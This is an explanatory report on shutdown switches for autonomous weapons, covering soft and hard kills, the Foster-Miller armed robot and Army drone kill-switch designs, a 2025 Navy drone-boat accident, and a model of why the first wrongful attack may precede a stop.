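# Shutdown switches for autonomous weapons, and why they may not stop the first wrongful attack

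## What shutdown switches are and which attacks they are meant to stop

A shutdown switch for an autonomous weapon is a device that stops the weapon from moving or firing when a person or an automatic trigger activates the switch. Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has activated them. They include some gun turrets, armed ground vehicles and loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors find a target to dive on. If its sensors or software fail, an autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets, and a working switch stops it. Scharre warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that, in the extreme case, such a weapon could continue until its magazine is empty.

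A shutdown switch may not protect the first person the weapon targets. Suppose a sentry robot guards the fence of a military base at night. Its thermal camera detects a man walking towards the fence, its software classifies him as an armed intruder, and the gun fires a short burst. The man is a farmer carrying a shovel. An operator watching on screen sees the mistake and presses the stop button, and the gun shuts down a few seconds later. The switch has worked, and the next person to walk along the fence is safe from the gun, but the burst has already hit the farmer. The switch could have helped him only if the stop had taken effect before the gun fired.

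### Soft kill and hard kill

A soft kill is a stop command sent to the robot over a wireless link. It fails if the transmitter, the radio path, the receiver, or the software that reads and carries out the command fails. A hard kill is an onboard hardware switch that cuts power to the robot or to its firing circuit. A person can trigger it by hand or by radio, or an automatic device can trigger it, such as a timer that trips when an expected radio message fails to arrive. Because the switch physically breaks the circuit, it can work even if the control program has frozen. Engineers have built shutdown devices into machines including an armed ground robot from the American company Foster-Miller and a group of test drones at the US Army Research Laboratory.

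"Soft kill" mostly describes how the order reaches the robot (by radio), while "hard kill" mostly describes what the order does (cut power), so the two are not exact opposites. For example, a relay that cuts the firing circuit when it receives a radio signal is a hard kill, but it needs a working link just as a soft kill does.

| How the order arrives | Software brings the robot to a stop | Hardware cuts the power |
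|---|---|---|
| By radio | Soft kill; needs the link and the software | Hard kill; needs the link |
| By a button on the robot | Ordinary stop button; needs the software and someone within reach | Hard kill; needs someone within reach |
| By an automatic trigger | Programmed stop; needs the software | Hard kill; reacts only to conditions its designers foresaw |

A shutdown button on the weapon's hull works even when an enemy jams every radio frequency, but someone has to approach a malfunctioning armed machine to press it.

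Some engineers define "soft kill" and "hard kill" only by their effect, regardless of the channel used. They call any orderly stop that leaves the computer running a soft kill, and any loss of power a hard kill. In air defence, people use the terms for stopping an enemy's weapon, not their own. A soft kill means jamming or decoying an incoming missile or drone, as a warship's "soft-kill system" does, and a hard kill means destroying it.

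### Stop categories in industrial machines

Makers of factory machines have more settled terms for what a stop does. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Robot makers repeat these categories in their manuals, as in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. The American standard NFPA 79 also uses numbered categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

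A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. Schneider Electric uses the standard's term for it, an "uncontrolled stop". According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in such a stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the machine brakes along its path and goes off once the machine stands still. On one of ABB's robot controllers, the motors bring the arm to rest and the power goes off after about one second, according to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. A category 2 stop is a controlled stop after which the machine stays powered.

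A machine may have all three stop categories, depending on its risks. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, allows only categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in danger and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

A hard kill that cuts all power to an armed robot corresponds to a category 0 stop. If the hard kill cuts power only to the firing circuit, the gun stops under category 0 but the vehicle keeps driving. A soft kill can match category 1 or category 2, depending on how the software handles the command. If it leaves the whole robot energised, it resembles category 2, the only category that wenglor excludes for emergencies.

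The comparison should not be taken much further, because the categories don't specify how the stop order arrives and they suit machines whose danger lies in moving parts. A robot arm is mostly harmless without power, but a flying drone falls on whatever is below it, and a turret that loses power in mid-swing may come to rest pointing anywhere. One second is a short time for a factory arm, but a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute fires ten rounds in that time. Safing is a more useful notion for weapons. It means putting the weapon into a state in which it cannot fire, whether or not the vehicle carrying it has stopped, though it cannot stop bullets already in the air.

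### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from selecting a target to attacking it. The US military's main policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, lists functions that a machine can take over in and around that sequence. In the sentry robot's case they would run roughly as follows:

1. The camera acquires a potential target: a warm shape moves into view.
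2. The software tracks the shape from frame to frame.
3. The software identifies it, which here means assigning it, wrongly, to the class of armed intruders.
4. If the design includes this step, the robot cues the operator by marking the shape on a screen.
5. The robot, or the operator, selects the shape as a target. The engagement proper begins here.
6. With several targets in view, the software ranks them.
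7. The software times the shot, and the gun fires.
8. A guided munition would now steer itself to the target. A bullet simply flies.

A stop that takes effect at any point before the shot prevents the attack. After the shot, it can prevent only the next one, unless the weapon is a guided munition with an in-flight abort command. The sentry's software made its mistake at identification, before the engagement began, but a wrong classification isn't visible from outside. The first visible sign of the error may be the burst of fire, unless the robot alerts the operator and the picture is good enough to tell a shovel from a rifle.

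The person who switches the weapon on cannot prepare for a particular moment either. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the attack. They list deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms as useful controls, along with limits on target types, area and duration. They are right to put a person's ability to supervise and step in under a separate heading, because a weapon can have an excellent off-switch while nobody is watching it.

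Some of these steps may also happen outside the weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. If a force uses such software, a switch on one drone disables only that drone, and the software can assign the same wrong target to another.

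### Who can intervene

Scharre distinguishes three ways in which a person can control an autonomous machine, and a shutdown switch has a different job in each.

In semi-autonomous operation, which many people call "human in the loop", the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. The sentry would show the farmer's outline and hold its fire until the operator agreed. The operator can prevent the attack by refusing, and the switch is there in case the sentry fires without approval. The operator can misread the outline too.

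The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is looser than this picture suggests. The Department of Defense requires an operator to have selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, though some lock on to a target only after launch, and relies on tactics to make it likely that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. The operator may have no way to reverse that choice after launch. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the online journal Just Security, describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the original approval covers hunting them down one by one.

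In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", the machine continues unless a person stops it. The sentry case works this way. Shutdown switches matter most in this arrangement because the operator's inaction lets the machine proceed. Scharre expects some delay in practice between a failure and its correction, because communicating and recognizing the failure both take time.

In fully autonomous operation, known as "human out of the loop", nobody can supervise the weapon and step in when it fails. Its soft kill, if it has one at all, is then useless, leaving only any automatic cut-off the designers installed. Just Security gives the example of the Russian V2U loitering munition, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. That account is based on Ukrainian intelligence.

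The same hardware can be used in more than one of these arrangements. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a person back in the loop. Weapons may also move the other way, from having a person in the loop to having one on the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the shift in the doctrine does happen, human control will depend more on the ability to interrupt the system.

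### Autonomous weapons, unintended engagements and wrongful ones

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's definition is a convenient reference. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the department had changed its 2012 wording only by dropping "human" before "operator", and that it still defined an operator as a person. The text dates from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

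Under this definition, a weapon with a stop button is still autonomous. The department defines supervised weapons as autonomous weapons that let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows some damage before the operator acts, and it doesn't specify whether killing one farmer would be unacceptable. A weapon that reliably got its first target wrong could arguably meet the definition, provided that someone could stop it soon afterwards.

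The department calls what happened at the fence an unintended engagement, which means an attack on people or things that the commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department lists human error, software faults, degraded communications, jamming and cyber-attacks among the possible causes of failure. Several of these could both cause the wrong attack and block the radio command to stop it.

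A wrongful engagement is a wider category. It covers any attack on a person or object that the operator did not intend to attack or that the law of war protects. An attack can therefore be wrongful even if the operator intended it. Suppose the man at the fence is an enemy soldier with his hands raised in surrender, but the thermal image is too coarse to show his hands. The operator takes him for a hostile soldier and wants the robot to fire, and it does. The attack is wrongful because the law protects a soldier who is surrendering. "Wrongful" here describes the outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame.

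Shutdown switches, however fast, are poorly suited to stopping attacks of this sort. An operator has to notice an error before using a manual stop, and this operator believes he is watching a lawful attack. An automatic cut-off that reacts to a lost radio link or an electrical fault would not trigger either, because every part of the robot is working as designed.

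## How an armed robot and a group of test drones are shut down

Two published designs are detailed enough to trace a stop order from the operator to the part that loses power. Foster-Miller filed a patent in April 2007 for an armed ground robot with two separate radio shutdown systems. In 2019 the US Army Research Laboratory described a kill switch for up to eight research drones. Both designs use a relay, a switch that lets a weak electrical signal open or close a circuit carrying much more power. The robot is designed to make its gun safe if the radio link is lost, whereas the drones are designed to keep flying.

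### The armed robot's two radio links

Morin, Deguire and colleagues (2011), in *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method*, describe a small tracked robot, built on the chassis of Foster-Miller's Talon, with four cameras and an M249 light machine gun on a motorized mount. An operator drives it, aims the gun with a joystick and fires it by radio from up to 800 metres away, so a person makes every decision to shoot. The inventors wrote that the military had not yet deployed such a robot, mainly because of safety concerns. They wanted a gun that fires only when the operator intends it to, stops when the operator wants it to, and isn't set off by a fault.

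The operator has two devices, each with its own radio link to the robot. The control unit has the joysticks, the firing switches and a stop switch. The kill switch is on a handheld module, which has its own power source and uses a different radio protocol, so the kill switch still works if the control unit's program crashes or its battery runs out.

Pressing the stop switch sends a message over the control link to the robot's main controller. The controller then moves a small fork against the gun's safety button to keep the gun from firing. The stop switch is a soft kill, although it locks the gun mechanically.

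The kill switch bypasses the main controller. It sends a radio message to a "power interrupt module" on the robot. The module sits between the battery and the rest of the electronics and has its own radio and controller. When it receives the message, it performs a hard kill by opening a relay that cuts power to the whole robot, so the tracks stop and the firing circuit goes dead.

Morin and colleagues prefer to give the kill link a longer range than the control link, so that an operator can still cut the power of a robot that has driven out of the control unit's reach. They also describe a start-up routine that keeps the robot off by default. When someone connects the battery, the interrupt module's radio switches on for three seconds in every ten. The relay closes only if the radio picks up the handheld module and nobody is pressing the kill switch, so a crew that left the kill switch at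 base could not start the robot.

### Why the gun's safety may stay off after a power cut

The robot's electronics control the fork that moves the gun's safety button, and the kill switch cuts power to those electronics. Morin and colleagues write that the kill switch typically removes only the vehicle's power, so the fork stays where it was. If the operator had already armed the gun, its safety stays off.

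The kill switch leaves the firing circuit without power, so the gun cannot fire through its electrical trigger. But it does not put the gun's own mechanism into its safe position, so a soldier who walks up to recover the robot may find a loaded machine gun with the safety off.

In one of the patent's claims, the kill link moves the safety as well as cutting power, and the inventors mention that the interrupt module's controller could do this. The fork would have to finish moving before its power was cut, which would delay the shutdown slightly and involve a moving part that can jam. With the typical version, an operator whose control link still works could get a similar result by pressing the stop switch and then the kill switch, but someone watching a gun fire at the wrong person is unlikely to want to wait between the two.

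### Heartbeats

With a heartbeat, the robot reacts when an expected message goes missing, so it can respond even if a stop command never arrives. Foster-Miller's design uses heartbeats on both links.

The control unit sends a short message at regular intervals. If the messages stop arriving, the robot's main controller pushes the gun's safety on and cuts power to the firing circuit. The gun then stays safe until the operator resets the first arming switch, so it does not re-arm by itself when the radio recovers. The kill module sends its own regular messages, and if those stop, the relay opens and the whole robot loses power. Broken or incomplete signals can also count as a lost link.

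A robot that drives out of range, or whose antenna breaks, should therefore make its gun safe without a stop order from the operator. Jamming, which a later section covers, should have the same effect as long as the receiver detects that the heartbeats have stopped.

Heartbeat signals confirm only that the radio link works, so they cannot stop a gun from firing at the farmer while the link is up.

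The gun also stays live for a while after the link fails. If heartbeats come every *T* seconds and the controller waits for *n* missed heartbeats in a row, the delay can reach about *n* × *T* seconds. With a heartbeat every tenth of a second and a limit of five, that is half a second, or five rounds from a gun that fires 600 a minute. These numbers are only illustrative, because Morin and colleagues specify neither the interval nor the limit.

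A short limit makes the gun safer but less dependable. The 800-metre range holds only in a clear line of sight. In *Pandora's Box*, Shay (2010), a US Army lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College, writes that concrete, stone and steel severely weaken the radio signals of ground robots, and that in towns the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards. A robot that safes its gun at every interruption could lose the use of it when turning a corner, perhaps just as it meets an enemy. If this happened often, soldiers would have a reason to ask for a longer limit, which would leave the gun live for longer after a real failure.

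### The firing sequence

Foster-Miller's robot also has a safeguard that works before the first shot. To fire the gun, the operator has to do the following in order:

1. Insert a key in the first arming switch, choose single shots or automatic fire, and give the switch a quarter turn. The robot takes the gun's safety off, enables the firing circuit and sends back a confirmation that lights a lamp.
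2. Lift the cover of the second arming switch and flip it. The robot supplies power to the firing circuit, and another lamp lights up.
3. Lift the cover of the fire switch and push it up. The gun fires one shot or, in automatic mode, fires for 2.2 seconds.

If the operator uses the switches in the wrong order, the controllers report an error and the firing circuit stays off. Turning off either arming switch disarms the gun. The operator has to push the fire switch again for another automatic burst, so one push should produce at most one burst. A 2.2-second burst at 600 rounds a minute is 22 rounds.

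This sequence can prevent a first wrongful shot caused by a knocked switch, a stray signal or an operator who forgets that the gun is live. It doesn't help when the operator deliberately fires at the wrong person.

Most of that protection depends on a person working the fire switch. Suppose an engineer keeps all of this hardware but lets targeting software send the fire signal. The software can't shoot unless the gun is armed, so the operator turns both arming switches at the start of the night, which leaves the safety off and the firing circuit powered. When the farmer walks up to the fence, the software classifies him as an intruder and fires. No automatic safeguard prevents the first shot, because the operator completed every arming step correctly hours earlier and both radio links are working.

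Turning on the arming switches shows that someone wanted the gun to work that night, but only the fire switch is tied to a particular target at a particular moment. A designer could restore the protection by making the operator flip the second arming switch for each new target, though the weapon would then depend on a person again.

Armies are already testing software that takes over some part of fire control. A June 2026 photograph by Kowal (2026) in *Tech Test* shows a vehicle under test at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army range in Maryland. According to the caption, its remotely operated weapon station ran "simultaneous weapon autonomy technology for fire control". It is unclear from the caption whether a person still gives the order to fire, and the usefulness of an arming sequence like Foster-Miller's would depend on that.

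### From the patent to Iraq

Morin and colleagues describe a design in their patent but report no trials, failure rates or stopping times, so the patent doesn't show how well the design performs. They add that some versions of the invention need not achieve all of its safety aims.

The closest thing to a service record comes from SWORDS, an armed robot that Foster-Miller developed with the US Army. It used the same Talon chassis and the same type of machine gun as the robot in the patent. According to a press report quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2007), earlier machines sometimes spun out of control, and weak signals could delay their orders by as much as eight seconds. These problems led to more safeguards. The modified SWORDS ignored any command that did not arrive right away, and it had a three-part arming process and a kill switch.

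It makes sense to ignore a late order to fire, because eight seconds after the operator sends it, a civilian may be standing where the enemy was. Ignoring a late order to stop makes less sense, since a late stop is better than none, but the report doesn't mention an exception for stop orders. Heartbeats like those in the patent would largely solve this problem, because a link bad enough to delay a stop order by seconds would probably lose heartbeats too, and the gun would go safe anyway.

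The Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in June 2007. Shay writes that the test ended before they had fired a shot, and that the Army never publicly explained exactly what had happened. She quotes a project official who said that "some technical issues still remain" and that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty. According to Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a Foster-Miller executive said that the robots were stuck behind sandbags. Senior Army leaders had safety concerns about sending them on combat missions. If the robots never fired in combat, their time in Iraq cannot show whether the switches would have stopped an attack on the wrong target. It does suggest that the new safeguards had not convinced the commanders.

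### A kill switch for eight drones

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) gives the design and test results for a device built at the Army Research Laboratory to let one person bring down any of its test drones, or all of them together. The laboratory's safety rules assigned an observer to every test drone and also required an operator ready to take over, which becomes impractical when many drones fly together. The staff worried most about a "fly away", in which a faulty drone leaves its approved area and may endanger people or end up in unauthorized hands. They preferred to crash the drone rather than let it escape.

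Each drone carries an "air unit" made of a small microcontroller board, a radio, a relay and a separate battery. The relay sits in the wire that supplies power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable. Because the air unit has its own battery and radio, it can still cut the power after the flight controller has failed. The operator on the ground has a rugged case with eight numbered kill switches, a "revive-all" switch, a kill-all switch that overrides all the others, and lights that show the state of each unit.

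The ground station sends a heartbeat every 150 milliseconds, and each air unit answers with its own number. If a unit hasn't answered for 15 cycles, or about 2.25 seconds, its light goes out to show the operator that the link is lost. Kill orders repeat at the same interval while the switch is on, so a unit that misses one can still receive the next.

The limit had to be as high as 15 missed cycles because the ground radio could lose replies. When all eight air units answered at once, it might pick up only some of the replies, for example four, and which ones it received seemed to be random. If each reply has an even chance of arriving, independently of the others, a healthy unit will miss 15 cycles in a row with a probability of (1/2)¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. A limit of five cycles would warn the operator after only 0.75 seconds, but the chance of missing five in a row is 1 in 32, so the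 lights would constantly go out for healthy units.

The independent shutdown system protected against faults in the drone, but its own radios had another, more serious fault. Their memory could hold twenty 19-byte messages, the size used by their built-in message format. If a twenty-first arrived at the same time, the radio crashed until someone switched it off and on again. Marshall and Everson therefore switched to a simpler mode and cut every message, including the kill order, to one byte. They still strongly recommended a different radio for future versions.

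### What the tests found

In a bench test, Marshall and Everson connected all eight air units, with a small light in place of each relay. The kill signal took effect within a fraction of a second, even when they used several switches at once. The confirmation lights on the ground station sometimes lagged when all the units shut down together, so an operator who hit kill-all might briefly wonder whether it had worked.

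They then took three air units to an open field. One was attached to a drone on the ground 7 metres away, with its rotors spinning. The kill switch cut the power to the drone's flight controller within a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about another 2.5 seconds. The electronics that drive the motors had a separate power supply that bypassed the relay.

Marshall and Everson thought the delay was probably acceptable for their purpose, but it could matter for a drone in the air. A drone that kept flying at 10 metres a second would cover another 25 metres during the delay. The delay also points to a general limit of hard kills, which is that a relay stops only the parts that draw power through it. Foster-Miller's design powers the firing circuit through the relay. If an armed robot's gun had a separate supply, as the drone's motors did, opening the relay might stop the vehicle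 but leave the gun working.

For the range test, the engineers put one air unit in the cab of a truck and drove it to the far end of the field, 664 metres from the ground station. The link held the whole way except for several dropouts, each shorter than a few seconds. After they turned the ground station's antenna to a better angle, they saw no more dropouts. The kill switch still worked within a fraction of a second. The radio's maker gives a range of 28 kilometres in a clear line of sight, so the field was too short to find the limit.

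These results are encouraging but limited. Marshall and Everson don't say how many times they pressed each switch, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. None of the tests took place in flight. Marshall and Everson expected the radio link to be better in the air than along the ground but had not checked, and they recommended further tests of the range and of how each drone responds to a power cut. The tests show only that, on the ground and over a good link, the device quickly cut power to the part it was wired to. They did not examine whether an operator would notice an error in time to prevent an attack.

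### Finding the faulty drone

With eight similar drones in the air, the operator may see that one is misbehaving without knowing which switch controls it. Marshall and Everson give this as one reason for the kill-all switch. If the operator can't identify the faulty drone, or several fail at once, the switch brings down all eight.

The lights on the ground station are little help in detecting a failed flight controller. A light shows that a drone's air unit is answering, but the air unit works independently of the flight controller, which allows the kill switch to work after the controller has failed. A drone with a failed controller may therefore be heading for the edge of the range while its light stays on.

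Someone sets each air unit's number with tiny switches before the flight. The unit reads the switches only at start-up, so that one shaken loose in mid-air cannot change the number. But if the person sets the wrong number, the operator may crash a healthy drone while the faulty one flies on.

Bringing down every drone is acceptable on a test range. In combat, it would mean giving up all the working weapons to stop a faulty one, possibly during an enemy attack. An operator might well try to identify the faulty drone first, and if it is armed, it could go on attacking in the meantime.

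The revive-all switch would need to be changed before anyone used it on armed machines. It restores power to every unit, including those whose own kill switches are still on, and those units shut down again only when the operator turns revive-all off. This does little harm on the laboratory's drones, because a flight controller that has lost power restarts disarmed. An armed robot would also have to restart with its gun disarmed, or revive-all could reactivate a gun that someone had shut down for good reason.

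### When the link fails

A missing heartbeat shuts something down in Foster-Miller's robot but only turns off a light in the laboratory's system.

| Link that fails | Automatic response | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's control link | Gun's safety goes on; firing circuit loses power | Gun stays safe until the operator re-arms it |
| Robot's kill link | Relay opens | Whole robot is off; the gun's safety typically stays where it was |
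| Drone's kill link | Warning light goes out after about 2.25 seconds | Drone flies on, and the operator cannot shut it down until the link returns |

The laboratory's engineers deliberately designed the relay in the air unit to be closed by default, so the drone keeps flying if the air unit loses its power or its link. A ground robot that loses power stops, but a drone falls. If the relay opened whenever the heartbeat failed, brief dropouts like some of those in the truck test could crash a healthy drone in flight.

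But the choice means the kill switch may fail when it is most needed. Its main purpose is to stop a drone from flying away, but the link weakens with distance. If the link fails before the kill switch is used, the switch has no effect. The ground station also runs on mains electricity, so a power cut there would disable every kill switch at once while the drones kept flying.

Many small drones have other options when they lose their control link. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), they may hover, fly home or make a forced landing, depending on their autopilot settings. These responses avoid an immediate crash, but they need a working flight controller, and the laboratory built its kill switch for cases in which the flight controller has failed. Marshall and Everson wanted to add a controlled landing so that the operator would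 not have to wreck the drone every time to end a flight.

An armed drone would need a combination of these behaviours. If its link failed, one circuit could make the weapon safe while another kept the aircraft flying or brought it home. Foster-Miller's system already works somewhat like this, since losing the control link disables the gun but doesn't cut the vehicle's power. Even this arrangement would only prevent attacks after the link had failed.

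### Drone boats in 2025

A more recent accident shows the risk of a safety lock that accepts remote orders. In June 2025 the US Navy was testing self-driving boats off California for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. The defence news site DefenseScoop reports that the accident happened on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes what went wrong.

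Support boats were towing the drone boats out to sea. The drones' engines were in neutral, and a safety lock was supposed to keep their autonomy software off until they were far enough from shore. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that disabled the lock. It switched to autonomous mode, which required it to stay at least 80 metres from every other object, while it was still tied to its towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned and came back towards him at speed. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone first moved.

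The towboat captain had no way to take control of the drone. Holding a kill switch might have helped him, at least before he went overboard. The same problem could arise with Foster-Miller's robot and the laboratory's drones, because an operator holds the radio kill switch and the person in most danger may be someone else.

A stopped machine can also be dangerous. Reuters reported that in another Navy test a few weeks later, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly and a second one rammed it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters did not report that anyone had used a kill switch on the stalled boat, but shutting down one boat in a moving group could create the same kind of obstacle.

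After the June accident, the drone boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode. According to Manson, quoted by Isegoria, the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Foster-Miller's arming sequence would have made the operator's slip harder, since it requires a key and several deliberate movements in a fixed order. But the operator makes all those movements at the control unit, which sends them to the robot as radio messages. The new button is on the boat, so a mistaken message from the dock should no longer be enough to release the lock.

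## Why the first attack can come before the stop takes effect

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon has to notice a problem, recognize that the weapon has picked the wrong target and decide to stop it. The weapon may fire, perhaps several times, before the operator presses the switch. When the Army Research Laboratory's engineers pressed a kill switch, the drone's flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but they already knew that they wanted to shut the drone down.

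### Damage potential

Scharre bases his analysis of autonomous weapons on their damage potential, which is the harm a weapon could do, if it failed, before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Damage potential depends partly on what he calls the inherent hazard, meaning what the weapon does and where. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on the delay before correction, the rate of attack, the ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can travel. A long-range bomber loaded with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more harm than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

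A shutdown switch limits a weapon's damage potential only by shortening the delay before the weapon stops. By the time the operator reaches for the switch, other people have already determined the other factors by designing the weapon, loading it and choosing where to send it. The switch also does not make the initial failure less likely. Scharre treats the probability of a failure and its consequences as separate parts of the risk, and damage potential belongs to the consequences.

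He illustrates the importance of speed with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel and a brake. If the car is moving at highway speed in dense traffic and the person inside isn't paying attention, the wheel gives "merely the illusion of control". An attentive driver in a slow car may still fail to prevent a collision, but can use the brake to keep the car from hitting one pedestrian after another.

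Scharre applies the same reasoning to weapons. A supervisor may learn of a failure only after it has happened, so he cannot necessarily prevent it, but he can limit the damage. The crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries did this in 2003, when they regained control of their weapons after shooting down friendly aircraft (described in a later section). Scharre still wants people to stay in control wherever communications allow it, partly because they can stop a second and third mistake.

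### A model of the delay

Scharre gives no formula for the number of wrong attacks. The model below is this report's own, and its numbers are invented to show how the delays combine.

The clock starts when the weapon selects a wrong target. The model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Time of the first shot | 2 seconds |
| *τ* | Interval between shots | 3 seconds |
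| *M* | Shots the weapon carries | 10 |
| *e* | Time at which the error becomes visible to the operator | 0 or 3 seconds |
| *S* | Stopping time, from then until the weapon can no longer fire | 6 seconds |

*V* is the length of the veto window, the period after target selection in which someone can still call off the attack. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) describes a level of control at which a program selects the target and a human has "restricted time to veto". The stopping time *S* includes noticing the error, deciding to stop the weapon, sending the order and waiting for the mechanism to respond.

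The stop takes effect at *e* + *S*. The number of shots is then:

- zero, if *e* + *S* is less than *V*;
- otherwise, the smaller of *M* and 1 + ⌊(*e* + *S* − *V*) / *τ*⌋.

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The 1 is the first shot, and the rest of the expression is the number of further shots fired before the stop. A shot fired at the same moment as the stop still counts.

Suppose ten farm workers are walking along the fence and the sentry robot mistakes them all for intruders. Each "shot" is a short burst at one person. The sentry selects the first worker at time 0, fires the first shot at 2 seconds, and then fires at another worker every 3 seconds.

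If the robot immediately shows the operator a picture clear enough to reveal the mistake, *e* is 0. The gun fires at 2 and 5 seconds and stops at 6 seconds, so two workers come under fire. If the operator can see the mistake only when the first worker falls, *e* is 3. The gun then fires again at 8 seconds and stops at 9 seconds, so three workers come under fire.

In both cases the switch has spared most of the group, because without it the gun would have fired all ten bursts. The effect of a faster stop depends on when the error becomes visible:

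| Stopping time *S* | Bursts if the error is visible at once (*e* = 0) | Bursts if it is visible only at impact (*e* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 10 | 10 |
| 6 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 0 seconds | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, even an instant shutdown would not prevent the first burst, because the gun fired it a second before anyone could see that something was wrong. To prevent the first shot, the stopping time has to be shorter than *V* − *e*, the part of the veto window that remains once the error is visible. If the error becomes visible only after the shot, no switch that relies on a person seeing the error can be fast enough.

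A designer therefore has to make the error visible earlier, make the weapon fire later, or shorten the stopping time. The first two are safeguards that act before an attack, which a later section covers.

### Where the stopping time goes

A faster switch shortens only the last part of the stopping time. Suppose the radio message and the relay together take 0.6 seconds of the operator's 6-second stopping time. If engineers eliminated that delay, the stopping time would be 5.4 seconds, and the sentry would still fire two bursts in the first case and three in the second. The operator spends most of the time noticing and deciding, and the next section describes experiments that measured how long this takes.

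The fraction of a second matters more for a gun that fires without pausing. At 600 rounds a minute, *τ* is 0.1 seconds. If the error becomes visible only at 3 seconds and the stopping time is 6 seconds, the gun fires 71 rounds, assuming it carries that many. Cutting the stopping time by 0.6 seconds reduces that to 65. Firing six fewer rounds could save a life, but only that of someone the gun has not yet hit.

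Operators also need time to decide because their first impression may be wrong. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who may seem hostile until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator who takes that look may use up the veto window. But an operator who stops the weapon whenever he is unsure will sometimes stop it during a real attack, and his commander may not tolerate that for long.

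The most dependable way to send a stop order can also be slow. Scharre notes that armies and navies use today's supervised autonomous weapons on crewed ships, bases and vehicles. The controls are wired to the weapon, and if they fail, people can disable it by hand. Suppose a soldier on the base needs 20 seconds to run to the sentry and throw a switch on its hull. Even if the error is visible at once, the gun fires seven bursts before he can throw it. Running to the switch is still worthwhile, because a jammed radio order would never arrive and the gun would fire all ten bursts, but the soldier would be too late to protect the first worker.

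Stopping times vary, so an average can mislead. Suppose that the veto window is 4 seconds, the error is visible at once, and the operator's stopping time is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10 seconds. He prevents the first shot whenever he takes less than 4 seconds, which happens a quarter of the time, even though his average of 6 seconds is longer than the window. An operator may therefore stop some first attacks without being a safeguard that the people at risk could rely on.

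### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the weapon fires at constant intervals, every shot goes to a wrong target, the operator's first attempt to stop the weapon succeeds, and nobody can recall a shot already in flight.

Constant intervals are the least realistic of these assumptions. A sentry might fire at a whole group within two seconds and then detect nobody for an hour. A stop that took effect after 6 seconds would then save no one in the group, but even one that took several minutes would protect whoever came next. A commander could learn very little about either outcome from the average rate of attack.

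The operator's first attempt to stop a weapon may also fail, because he may see that something is wrong but not know what to do about it. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a series of equipment faults and automatic responses unfolded within 13 seconds. The operators reacted swiftly, but they took eight minutes to find a closed cooling valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find a valve that was stuck open. Some of their early corrections were wrong. Pressing a stop button is a much simpler task, since the operator does not have to understand the fault. His task is more like theirs when he has to work out which of several weapons has failed, or whether a weapon has failed at all.

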